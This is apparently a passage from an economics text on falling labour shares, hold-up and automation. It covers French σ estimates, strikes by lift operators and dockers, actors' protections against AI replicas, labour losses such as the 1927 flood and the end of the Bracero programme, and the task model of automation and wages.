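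This is partly because a σ of 2 is much lower than 6, but the models also treat old machines differently. In Blanchard's model, capital wears out at a fixed 10 per cent a year and must earn a fixed return. Pay relative to productivity and labour's share therefore eventually return to their starting points, whatever σ is. The lasting fall in the other model depends on firms keeping their machines for longer, and Caballero and Hammour offer no direct evidence that French firms did so.

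Blanchard concluded that a second change had begun in the mid-1980s, when firms started to employ fewer people than before at any given wage and amount of capital. Without this change, his model wrongly predicted that unemployment and capital's share would both fall. He suggested that firms might have been shedding surplus workers whom unions had previously made them keep, or adopting technology that favoured capital over labour. To find out which, he tested whether the production function had changed, but the result was inconclusive.

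Blanchard calculated the second change as a residual, setting it to whatever made his labour demand equation fit the data. With the change included, his model closely follows French unemployment and capital's share, but he acknowledged that this was largely by construction.

The accounts also made different predictions. Blanchard was cautiously optimistic because he expected higher profits to lead eventually to more investment and jobs. In the other model, unemployment stays near 12 per cent unless the institutions change.

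Evidence from other countries is mixed. Across 14 countries, Blanchard found a correlation of 0.40 between the wage push up to 1981 and the later fall in labour demand. He thought the wage push might have caused the fall if expensive labour had led firms to slowly develop technology that used less of it. This is Hicks's idea of induced innovation, and it would bring the two accounts much closer together.

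Ireland fits this pattern less well. Its wage push was smaller and later than the French one, and after the mid-1980s its wages fell sharply relative to productivity. Yet capital's share of Irish business income rose from about 20 to 34 per cent, and the fall in labour demand that Blanchard left unexplained was about as large as in France. French labour law can't explain the Irish changes, so some of the changes in France may also have had causes common to much of Europe.

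### Is σ really above 1?

Caballero and Hammour had evidence for a high σ, but it is weak. They used a relation between the cost of capital and the amount of capital per unit of output:

log(cost of capital) = constant − (1/σ) log(K/Y)

Using all French business capital from 1967 to 1995, they estimated σ at between zero and 0.75, depending on how they measured the cost of capital. But most of that capital was old, and its owners could no longer change its design. To isolate new equipment, they assumed that firms scrap 5 per cent of their production units each year and reorganise another 5 per cent. The output of new units is then this year's total output minus 90 per cent of last year's. For these new units, they estimated σ at between 2.38 and 6.54.

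Caballero and Hammour called this measure "very crude", and it is sensitive to the business cycle. If output grows by 3 per cent, from 100 to 103, new units appear to produce 13. If a recession keeps output at 100, they appear to produce only 10, or 23 per cent less, even if the new machines are identical. Such random errors make σ look too high in their equation. They also ran the regression in reverse, which makes σ look too low if there are random errors in the cost of capital. Their highest estimate for new equipment was then 1.80, compared with 0.21 for all capital. New equipment still looks much more flexible than old, but a σ of 6 is hard to defend.

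Berhold, Fehn and Thode, in *Falling Labor Share and Rising Unemployment*, found more support for a σ above 1. Using data from 1970 to 1995, they estimated a long-run σ of 1.9 to 2.2 for France and 1.4 to 1.7 for Germany. For the United States they estimated about 1.1, which they could not distinguish from 1. These estimates fit the labour shares, which rose and then fell in France and Germany but had no clear trend in the United States.

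The European estimates depend on a doubtful step. Their wage equation includes a time trend to capture technology making workers more productive, but Berhold and colleagues dropped it for France and Germany because it was not statistically significant. Under their formula, the trend is zero only if σ is exactly 1 or if there was no such progress in 25 years. A σ of 2 for France therefore requires assuming that technology did not make French workers more productive over that period.

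They also estimated what usually follows an unexpected rise in wages. Firms in all three countries moved towards more capital per worker, as the theory predicts. But unemployment returned to near its starting level after about nine years in France and Germany, and stayed higher only in the United States. This is nearly the opposite of what the hold-up explanation requires, although the estimates were imprecise after the first few years.

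In *Medium Run Redux*, McAdam and Willman (2012) explained the movements in euro-area income shares with a σ below 1 by letting the rates at which technology raises the productivity of labour and of capital vary over time. When σ is below 1, technology that makes workers more productive lowers labour's share, as in Samuelson's version of Kennedy's theory. Labour's share can therefore fall after a period of high wages even if σ never exceeds 1. This undermines the case for a high σ, which rested mainly on how far labour's share had fallen.

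The model's simulation also wrongly shows investment rising from about 23 to 26 per cent of output as firms adopt designs that use more capital. Caballero and Hammour admit that this did not happen in France, and say that the model would need a slowdown in productivity growth to match the data.

When an economy grows steadily, investment as a share of output equals the capital-output ratio (K/Y) multiplied by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates. The model assumes growth of 4 per cent and measures capital using a depreciation rate of 5.2 per cent. If growth slowed to 3 per cent, a K/Y of 2.85 would need investment of only about 23 per cent of output, the same as before.

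But slower growth could then have raised K/Y from 2.54 to 2.85 without a higher investment rate. The rise in French capital relative to output might therefore come largely from the slowdown, and so be weaker evidence than it appears that firms were replacing workers. Slower growth does not by itself explain why labour's share fell.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. Caballero and Hammour show that capital per worker grew faster between 1970 and 1990 in rich countries where the law required longer notice before dismissal and larger severance payments. Japan was the one clear exception. Their comparison does not control for other differences between the countries. The economist Giorgio Presidente has since tested hold-up more directly with data on robots.

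### High interest rates

Real interest rates in France were very low in the 1970s and very high in the 1980s and early 1990s. Expensive borrowing discourages investment, so it probably explains some of the unemployment. But it also makes capital more expensive relative to labour, which should have led firms to use less capital per unit of output. The capital-output ratio rose instead, and Caballero and Hammour took this as evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Their argument is weaker if slower growth raised the ratio.

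Blanchard rejected high interest rates as a cause of the rise in capital's share because he believed the long-run σ was at least 1. In that case, more expensive capital leaves capital's share unchanged or lowers it. If σ is below 1, as most estimates suggest, more expensive capital raises capital's share, and his argument fails.

Even then the effect is probably too small. Blanchard's model starts with a real interest rate of 5 per cent, depreciation of 10 per cent and a capital share of 30 per cent. If σ is 0.5, raising the interest rate to 7 per cent would eventually increase capital's share by about 2 percentage points, to 32 per cent, and reduce K/Y by about 6 per cent. In France, capital's share actually rose by 11 percentage points.

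### Markups and bargaining power

Labour's share can also fall because firms raise their prices relative to their costs. If σ is 1, this markup would have to rise by roughly 15 per cent to reduce labour's share from 70 to 60 per cent. Blanchard's labour demand data could not distinguish a higher markup from technology biased against labour, because both lead firms to employ fewer people at a given wage. McAdam and Willman found a rising markup in the euro area, which they attributed in an earlier version of their paper to the growth of services. If so, income may have shifted towards capital partly because services grew relative to manufacturing, whether or not any factory had replaced its workers.

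In a newer study, *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026) give markups a small role. Using data for Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 1960 to 2023, they separated slow trends from the business cycle, then sorted the causes of the trends by how output, pay, employment and profits moved together. For example, they counted a change as a labour-market factor if it moved pay and employment in opposite directions, and as labour-saving technology if it raised output but lowered both pay and employment.

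| Percentage change in the labour share | 1961–1980 | 1981–2000 | 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.8 | −10.2 | +0.7 |
| Labour-market factors | +3.4 | −7.3 | −2.4 |
| Labour-saving technology | −6.7 | −2.8 | +1.8 |
| Other technology | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Markups | +2.4 | −1.1 | +1.2 |

Bergholt and colleagues divided the labour-market factors further and found that workers' bargaining power had raised labour's share before 1980. After 1980, weaker bargaining power lowered the share by about 4 per cent, and growth in the number of people wanting work lowered it by another 3 per cent. If this is right, the wage push did partly reverse, and the fall in labour's share was not simply a delayed response to it.

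However, it is hard to distinguish hold-up from a rise in markups with this method. In the long run of Caballero and Hammour's simulation, output, pay and employment are lower relative to trend and profits are higher, which Bergholt and colleagues classify as a rise in markups. They attribute only about a tenth of the fall between 1981 and 2000 to markups, so hold-up on the scale of the simulation seems unlikely.

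The result also depends on which countries Bergholt and colleagues include. Without Spain, labour-saving technology becomes the larger cause, lowering labour's share by 3.8 per cent between 1981 and 2000, compared with 2.9 per cent for labour-market factors. The evidence on σ also changes with the choice of countries. In the main results, other technology raised labour's share, which they note a σ below 1 would explain, but the effect becomes slightly negative when they leave out France, Italy or Spain.

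## What firms did after strikes and after losing their workforce

Evidence from individual trades is more informative than national income shares, which cannot show what a particular owner did when workers stopped turning up. This holds only if strikes are considered separately from losses of workers that nobody expected to reverse.

Strikers intend to return to their jobs, so a strike idles machines only temporarily. In the earlier example of twenty years of replacement, each machine earned $300,000 a year above its wage bill, so a one-week strike once a decade would cost its owner about $5,800, or less than $600 a year. That loss is far too small to justify the labour-saving design, which cost $15,000 a year more at the old wage and still needed seven workers, who could also strike. If many workers moved away permanently, owners with idle machines would bid up the wages of those who remained,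 and the labour-saving design would become cheaper once the wage passed $55,000. A strike can have a similar effect if it raises pay permanently or convinces owners that worse stoppages are coming.

### New York's lifts

On 24 September 1945, 11,000 lift operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945). A day later the strike had spread to 2,000 buildings, and the same newspaper's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945) put the number of idle clothing workers at 250,000. Both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day, according to its *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

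The figure of 250,000 overstates how far the clothing trade depended on lift operators, because many of the clothing workers could have climbed the stairs but would not cross a picket line. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on this strike and a dock strike soon afterwards, argues that historians have underrated such solidarity.

Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, gives the popular account, in which the 1945 strike got people to use driverless lifts. The industry had such a lift by 1900, but passengers walked out when they saw no operator. After the strike, building owners demanded a change, and lift makers tried to reassure the public with a recorded voice, a red stop button and advertisements showing children pressing the buttons.

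The push-button lifts of 1900 could not have replaced operators in a skyscraper. They had been going into private houses and small blocks of flats since the 1890s, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray in Elevator World. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if it moved slowly. In the 1920s engineers at Otis, the leading American lift maker, worked out how to stop a lift accurately at speed and designed a car that collected everyone going the same way. Their version for busy buildings still had an operator, who pressed the floor buttons and closed the doors. The version without an operator went mostly into quieter buildings such as blocks of flats. In a block of flats, an Otis employee calculated in 1927, two lifts running day and night needed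 four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year.

In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Nichols (2018), an Otis engineer, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. He presumably means the first in a large office building. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's statement that a new electronic control system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time, and that it cost only 2½ per cent more to install than ordinary lifts. In January 1952, Otis's engineers still had little field information about passengers in automatic office lifts, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study*.

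New York had also had lift strikes before. *Elevator Men Quit, N. Y. Climbs Stairs*, a newspaper report from soon after the First World War, describes owners looking for the women who had run the lifts in wartime. In March 1936 more than 10,000 operators ended a fortnight's strike affecting 2,500 buildings, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936) reported. That was longer than the 1945 strike, and the occupation went on growing afterwards. The U.S. Census Bureau counted these numbers in the whole country:

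| Year | Lift operators | Dockers |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 68,000 | 74,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 | 74,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 | 73,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 | 61,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 | 47,000 |

The 1945 strike may still have persuaded Otis to finish the doors and controls sooner, much as the Lancashire strikes of 1824 led mill owners to turn to Richard Roberts. But the dates fit just as well with automatic elevators spreading once they worked in tall buildings and cost little extra.

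Owners of existing buildings were slow to automate their lifts. In November 1963, eighteen years after the strike, the Empire State Building still employed 100 operators for its 74 lifts. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports that the management was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That payback period implies that each operator cost about $6,150 a year. The president of the operators' union estimated that their number in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. A developer putting up a new tower could have avoided hiring operators by spending an extra 2½ per cent on the lifts, whereas the Empire State Building had to replace equipment that still ran.

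People often tell the story of lift operators because their occupation disappeared completely. The economist James Bessen examined the 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only this one, according to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Because the case is often chosen for its unusual outcome, it is a poor guide to what usually follows a strike.

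### The docks

American dockers had more warning than the lift operators, and those on the West Coast agreed to mechanisation in return for payment. Gangs of men had loaded ships by hand, carrying sacks and crates into the hold and stacking them. According to Waterfront Action, a dockers' history site, unloading a ship full of bagged raw sugar took 6,650 hours of work, compared with 1,000 hours after sugar began to arrive loose in 1942 and leave the ship on conveyor belts.

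The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (Pacific Maritime Association, 1960), signed that October by employers and the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, let employers change methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". They could bring machines into the hold and remove an equal number of workers, as long as four stayed. If the two sides couldn't agree on the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator ruled. The union kept its claim to the work, so employers could stop doing many dock tasks but could not give them to anyone else.

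In return the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected, for a total of $29 million. The money paid for retirement and other benefits and guaranteed a minimum weekly income to fully registered men if the new methods cut their hours. It did not cover hours lost to slack trade, and it covered only men already registered, so the cost would shrink as they retired.

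The agreement also gave employers some protection against hold-up. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day, one day's share of the annual $5 million. This made the dockers' promise of restraint believable, because they stood to lose money the employers had not yet paid. But in 1971, five years after the agreement expired, the West Coast dockers began a strike that lasted more than 130 days in all. The issues included control of container work and a pay guarantee.

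Container shipping had started in 1956, and it saved far more labour than conveyor belts. According to Waterfront Action, it cut dock work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. The East Coast union, the ILA, resisted it. Marc Levinson, a historian of the container, writes that the union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours, and that a tax on containers was still paying for it in New York in 2005.

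Air Freight News (2023) reports that West Coast ports gained greatly as container traffic grew in the 1960s, while East and Gulf Coast ports, where union members resisted automation, gained less. The western ports would have gained even if their unions had also resisted automation, because trade with Asia was growing fast and went mainly through them. Growing trade also helps to explain why the number of dockers nationwide fell by less than a quarter in the 1960s, although containers cut the work on a ship by more than 90 per cent.

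Both unions did better for their members than for the people who might have followed them. In *Working Class New York* (2000), Joshua Freeman finds this pattern among the city's dockers, printers, electricians and clothing workers. Their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving those jobs for the next generation.

The remaining dockers still have a lot of bargaining power. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* puts average earnings for full-time registered workers on the West Coast at $243,000 in 2024. As with Marshall's plasterers, their wages are a small part of the cost of the goods they handle. A stoppage also now idles cranes and ships worth far more than the hooks and slings of 1950. So machines that replace most of a crew can leave the rest in a stronger position to strike.

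On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 ILA members struck at ports from Maine to Texas, the union's first strike along the whole coast since 1977. They went back to work after three days with an offer of 62 per cent more pay over six years, but left automation to further talks. In January 2025 the two sides agreed on a contract that runs to September 2030, and members approved it the next month with almost 99 per cent of the vote. The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, but according to press accounts they must hire at least one more docker for each extra crane.

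This is nearly the reverse of the 1960 agreement, which kept minimum crews for ordinary cargo but let employers bring in methods that needed fewer people. The new agreement requires a crew for machines nobody has bought yet, which in putty-clay terms makes some of the future equipment clay in advance. While it lasts, employers would still need dockers even if they replaced every crane, though they could buy fewer cranes or send cargo elsewhere.

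### Actors and digital replicas

Video game actors differed from the dockers in that their own work could be used to build the machine that might replace them. Given enough recordings, AI software can produce new speech in an actor's voice, or new movement based on an actor's performance. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, struck against the major game companies on 26 July 2024, with AI as the main unresolved issue, and suspended the strike on 11 June 2025. Members ratified the contract that July with about 95 per cent in favour.

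Under the contract, companies must now get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and disclose how they use it. Actors can also withdraw their consent to generating new material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep generating a striking actor's lines, and the strike might put little pressure on it. The clause does not stop a company from using a synthetic voice that isn't based on any covered performer, so the contract protects actors against their own replicas better than it protects the occupation as a whole.

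### Workers who did not come back

In the spring of 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees and forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Many were Black tenants and labourers on cotton plantations, where landowners had long used debt and intimidation to keep them. Once displaced, many moved north or to cities. In "When the Levee Breaks" (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu used their departure to study how landowners respond when they lose cheap labour.

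The study compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry, from before the flood until 1970. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in the flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover. Over the following years, landowners in the flooded counties moved to tractors and other machinery, and to larger farms, faster than those in the dry counties.

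The flooded counties modernised gradually, which fits a lasting shortage of labour better than the need to replace drowned mules and ruined equipment. Some owners would have bought replacements in any case, but if that were the whole explanation, the flooded counties should have modernised at once and the others should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. The landowners had not wanted the change and tried to stop people from leaving, because the old system of cheap labour and little machinery had suited them well.

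A second case, a change in immigration policy, involved no damage to property. The Bracero programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work, nearly half a million a year at its peak in the late 1950s. The government let the programme end in December 1964, partly in the hope of raising pay for American farm workers. In "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy" (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel tested whether ending it raised pay. They grouped states by how much of their seasonal farm labour had been Mexican in the 1950s and tracked wages and employment before and after the programme ended.

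Farm wages rose no faster in states that had lost many braceros than in states that had lost few or none, and farmers in the first group did not hire noticeably more Americans. They bought machines where suitable ones existed, and cut production of crops that still had to be harvested by hand, such as asparagus and strawberries. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had been working since the 1940s on a tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough to withstand it. Machines picked about 4 per cent of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and about 95 per cent in 1968.

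Both responses help explain why wages did not rise. If a machine can pick tomatoes for the equivalent of $2 an hour, no grower will pay people much more than that for long, even when workers are scarce. The harvester took over in four years, far faster than the twenty years in the replacement example, because the design was nearly ready and the growers had lost the workers they needed to pick by hand. A strike in 1955 might have frightened the same growers, but they would still have had no working harvester.

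In "Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change" (2023), Shmuel San tested whether the end of the programme also led to new inventions. He searched patent texts for crop names and compared crops that had relied heavily on braceros with crops that had not. After 1964, patents rose sharply for the crops that had lost the most labour, especially patents for the most labour-intensive tasks. This is some of the best evidence for Hicks's induced innovation, because the labour shortage came from a political decision rather than from anything inventors were doing.

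San also found that farm values fell in the places that had used the most braceros. New machines only partly offset the loss. So in the Bracero case, neither the landowners nor the workers who stayed gained much from the mechanisation that followed.

Ageing removes workers more slowly and across whole countries. In "Demographics and Automation" (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that a shortage of middle-aged people, who do most of the manual work in factories, drives automation. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55, and found that countries where this ratio was rising faster installed more robots. Ageing alone accounted for about a third of the differences between countries.

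Robots can hardly have caused the ageing, but something else, such as economic growth that also lowered birth rates, could have caused both. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing, and the link between ageing and robot adoption held. Within countries, the link was strongest in industries that employed many middle-aged workers and had many tasks that robots could do. Countries that were ageing faster also produced more automation patents. Firms could see this shortage coming and knew that it would last, so they had time to change equipment and confidence that the change would pay, which they seldom have during a strike.

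### Beyond the famous cases

Schiff warned in 1961 against inferring that a wage rise caused an investment merely because it came first, since new inventions, larger markets and fuller use of plant often happen at the same time. He described one study that had a comparison group, though its sample was small and local. In March 1956 the American minimum wage rose from 75 cents to a dollar an hour. Of 110 firms in low-wage industries in Oklahoma that had to raise pay, 34, or about a third, added new machinery that year. None of the 26 firms that already paid everyone more than a dollar did so.

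Coal mining provides better evidence on unions. From the late 1920s, American mines replaced hand shovellers with mechanical loaders, and they did so earlier in regions where wages were higher. Wages differed mainly because some regions were more unionised than others. In the early 1930s a few regions went back to hand loading for a while, a kind of reversal Schiff thought very rare. By the late 1930s the machines had improved so much that no realistic wage cut would have reversed the change.

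Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, looked for the same kind of effect across countries. In his model, a firm buys equipment and then bargains over pay. If the equipment cost C, a fraction s of that cost is lost when production stops, and the product earns R, the wage is

w = β[R − (1 − s)C]

where β is the workers' bargaining power. Suppose R is 180 and C is 100. If the firm could recover the whole cost, raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the wage from 40 to 56. If it could recover nothing, the wage would go from 90 to 126. Stronger workers should therefore give firms more reason to buy robots, which do not bargain, and the difference should be greatest in industries where equipment is hard to resell.

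Presidente measured sunk costs by the share of equipment that each American industry bought second-hand in 1994, reasoning that firms buy little second-hand where equipment is too specialised to resell. By this measure, car making and chemicals had the highest sunk costs and construction had the lowest. He then compared robot installations in 18 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1993 to 2015. He left out the United States because he had used its data to build the measure. His method compares industries within the same country and year, so a country's general tendency to adopt robots cannot explain the result.

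In industries with high sunk costs, labour-friendly institutions were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more robots installed per thousand workers each year. Of four measures of institutions, only the strength of employee representation was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Constitutional labour rights and the share of workers under union agreements were significant at a looser threshold, and union membership showed no effect. Presidente says his evidence is not necessarily causal.

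Japan also fits the theory poorly. Union agreements there cover well under 20 per cent of workers, as in the United States, yet Japanese car makers use about 100 robots for every thousand employees, as many as French car makers. Japan was the exception in Caballero and Hammour's comparison of labour laws and capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation fits Japan much better, because its population is ageing quickly.

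Presidente also found that overall investment in equipment was lower where institutions were more labour-friendly. This fits his model, since most equipment still needs workers and so remains exposed to hold-up. Caballero and Hammour, by contrast, found that total capital per worker grew faster where laws made dismissal expensive. Both results can be true, because they come from different periods and Presidente compares industries within countries. But they show that strong labour protection has no single predictable effect on how much firms spend on machines.

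Robots can also weaken unions. Massimo Anelli and his co-authors studied 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Employment there moved out of industries with strong unions, while membership within the exposed industries showed no clear fall. A country that installs many robots may therefore have weaker unions as a result, which would hide any tendency for strong unions to lead firms to install robots. This may partly explain why Presidente found no link between union membership and robot adoption.

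Studies can overstate how much strikes lead to automation, because workers sometimes strike in response to machines. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that new farm machinery caused unrest in England in the 1830s, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck in 2024 partly over automation that employers had not yet installed. If employers install the machines after such a strike, yearly data would make it look as though the strike caused the automation.

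*The robots strike back?* (*Transfer*, 2026) tested the link between strikes and robots in 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017 and found no conclusive evidence of a direct effect. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries with liberal labour relations, where the law leaves most matters to employers and individual workers, and with slower adoption in countries with more regulation and co-operation. One plausible reason is that regulated systems give workers a say in how firms introduce machines, so strikes can delay adoption, while employers elsewhere can respond to a dispute by automating. An average across both groups of countries would show little effect even if strikes affected automation in each, because the effects would offset each other.

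Workplace-level evidence also counts against the idea that firms automate simply because of conflict with their workers. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces in 28 countries. Workplaces with employee representation, such as a works council or union body, were more likely to use robots. Neither past strikes nor the representatives' influence over dismissals explained this link. It was strongest where unions and employers set wages centrally, which leaves representatives in a single workplace little power over pay. If firms bought robots to escape their workers' wage demands, the link should have been weakest there.

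Belloc and colleagues could explain the link between employee representation and robot use by the representatives' influence on training, working hours and the organisation of work. They suggest that representation makes robots easier to introduce, because workers who help to redesign their jobs resist less and learn the new jobs sooner. The effect appeared mainly in countries that were ageing fast, where firms may want robots for jobs they can't fill. The survey cannot rule out that well-run firms tend to have both robots and works councils.

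*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) followed German workers through the years in which their plants installed robots. Works councils, which German employees may elect to represent them to management, did not reduce robot adoption. Plants with a council bought higher-quality robots, trained more of their workers and had faster productivity growth afterwards. Their existing workers were also less likely to leave or lose their jobs when the plants installed robots, and older workers, who find it hardest to get another job, benefited most. The councils made less difference where labour was scarce and replacing workers was expensive, because firms there already had good reason to keep their workers.

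## The task model and the moving line between human and machine work

California's tomato harvester took over the picking in the 1960s, but crews still rode on the machine to sort the fruit until electronic sorters replaced many of them in the 1970s. Machines often take over a job in parts. An equation with one quantity of capital and one of labour can't show which part they will take over next. Since the late 1990s many economists have therefore modelled production as a list of tasks, with firms assigning each task to either people or machines.

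Joseph Zeira presented an early version of the task model in "Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth" (1998). In his model, inventions let machines do work that used to take labour, but the machines require more capital, so firms adopt them only where wages are high enough to justify the cost. Firms in a rich country may therefore use a machine that firms in a poor country do not, which widens the gap in output per worker. Zeira did not specify which kinds of task would be easiest to mechanise.

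### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed an answer for computers. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their earliest example was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. For many everyday tasks, though, nobody can write down the rules, because people can do them without being able to explain how. Autor and colleagues called these tasks non-routine, and gave examples of each kind:

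| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and communicating | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (such as a bank teller's) | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, testing hypotheses, managing people |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving lorries |

They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, to make people more productive at non-routine thinking, and to matter little for non-routine manual work. Their model has the form

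output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the first bracket, a computer is a perfect substitute for a person. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work has to fall with their price. Firms then use much more routine work, most of it done by computers, and this raises the marginal product of non-routine workers. People who can do either kind of work move to the non-routine kind.

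To test this, Autor and colleagues combined official job descriptions with data on American employment from 1960 to 1998. They scored workers' use of each kind of task, setting the 1960 average at 50. By 1998 the score for non-routine work with other people had risen to 62. The score for routine thinking rose to about 53 in 1970, then fell to 44. The changes were larger in industries that took up computers faster. They also occurred among workers at every level of education, so they were not simply a result of more people going to college. The model could explain about 60 per cent of the rise in relative demand for college graduates after 1970, and almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

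### Non-routine tasks that machines now do

Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples of everyday tasks that the computers of 2003 could not do. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and banks' software reads handwritten cheques from photographs. Medical diagnosis was already moving from human to machine work a decade ago. Bessen (2015) wrote in *Toil and Technology* that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. Language models now draft legal documents, write sales pitches and test hypotheses. People still do most of the cleaning and managing, and driverless lorries are at an earlier stage than driverless taxis.

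The 2003 paper described the limits of computers "at present" and mentioned that software able to recognise patterns was under development. But later models often treated non-routine tasks as permanently human. Susskind (2016), in *Technology and Employment*, argued that this relied on an outdated picture of artificial intelligence, in which programmers write down the rules a human expert follows. Newer systems use large amounts of data and processing power to do the same task differently, so it no longer matters much that the expert can't explain the rules.

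Autor and colleagues noted that cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, although the machines could not check a signature or make polite conversation. They also noted that engineers can often automate a task by simplifying its surroundings. A robot can fit a windscreen on an assembly line because every car arrives in the same position.

Susskind suggested asking how "routinisable" a task is, and argued that in the end every task is routinisable at some cost. His examples can't prove such a general claim, but they show that a list of tasks computers can't do can become outdated. They also shift attention from the kind of task to the cost of having a machine do it.

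### How costs divide the tasks

The version of the model that most economists now use comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*. Suppose a product needs 100 tasks, and number them so that people's advantage over machines grows along the list. If a worker earns w a year and can do a units of some task, each unit costs w/a. If a machine costs r a year and can do b units, each unit costs r/b. The firm gives the task to the machine if

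r/b < w/a

For example, a worker who earns $50,000 a year and sorts 10,000 crates costs $5 a crate. A machine that costs $30,000 a year and sorts 7,500 crates costs $4 a crate, so the machine is used even though the worker is faster. Further along the list, machines become worse relative to people, until people are cheaper. The point where this happens is the automation boundary, which divides the tasks performed by capital from those performed by labour.

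Either technology or cost can hold the boundary in place. Machines may be unable to do the next task, as with lifts in busy New York office buildings before about 1950, or they may be able to do it but cost more than people, like the automatic feeder in the replacement example before wages rose. A wage rise, a tax on employment or a cheap loan can move a boundary set by cost as soon as firms can replace their equipment. If the limit is technical, these changes cannot move the boundary until somebody invents the machine, although they may encourage inventors to try.

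*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves at a task as data from doing that task accumulate. People keep doing many tasks long after AI can do them, because computing power is expensive and the AI is still inefficient. The survival of a job therefore may not mean that machines can't do it. If capital stays fixed and firms eventually automate everything, the share of tasks left to people falls more and more slowly. For instance, it might halve between year 10 and year 40, then take until year 160 to halve again.

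In this model, workers help to train the machines that replace them, because their work supplies data. The boundary can also move back, so that machines do fewer tasks. If products made with data-rich tasks can easily substitute for other products, firms concentrate their capital on those tasks, which then generate even more data, and people may take back some of the other tasks.

### When automation lowers wages

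Automation has two opposing effects on pay. It makes production cheaper, which raises output, and it leaves people with fewer tasks. Suppose that firms spend the same amount on each of the 100 tasks whatever its price, which means that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If machines do a fraction γ of the tasks, labour's share of income is 1 − γ, and with output Y and L workers the wage is

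w = (1 − γ) × Y/L

For small changes, this gives

change in wage = productivity gain − displacement

where each is a percentage. The productivity gain is the growth in output, and the displacement is the fraction of people's tasks that machines take over.

If machines do 35 of 100 tasks and people do the other 65, labour's share is 65 per cent, as in the strike example. Automating one more task takes away one of the 65 that people do, so displacement is about 1.5 per cent however good the machine is. But the productivity gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the workers it replaces.

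| Machine's cost compared with workers' | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital fixed | Wage after capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.5% | +0.2% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −0.9% | +1.1% |
| 20% | +1.6% | 0.0% | +2.5% |
| 10% | +2.3% | +0.7% | +3.7% |
| 1% | +4.7% | +3.1% | +7.5% |

A machine that costs 90 per cent as much as the workers hardly raises output. The displaced workers crowd into the other 64 tasks, and the wage falls by almost the full 1.5 per cent. If the amount of capital is fixed, the wage falls unless the machine can do the task for about a fifth of the workers' cost or less. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo call barely cheaper machines "so-so technologies" and argue that they threaten wages more than brilliant ones do. Self-service checkouts are a common example, since they save the shop little and the customer does much of the scanning.

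Where cost sets the boundary between human and machine work, a firm is close to indifferent between a worker and a machine for the next task to be automated. A small improvement in the machine will therefore save the firm little at first, but an invention that overcomes a technical limit can make machines much cheaper than workers from the start.

The last column shows what happens if automation raises the return on capital and people respond by saving and investing more, until the return falls back to its original level. In the first row, this takes about 5 per cent more capital. With the return unchanged, the whole saving from the machine goes to workers, so even a so-so machine raises the wage slightly. Automation can therefore lower pay in the short run and raise it in the long run. Labour's share of income still falls from 65 to 64 per cent in every row.

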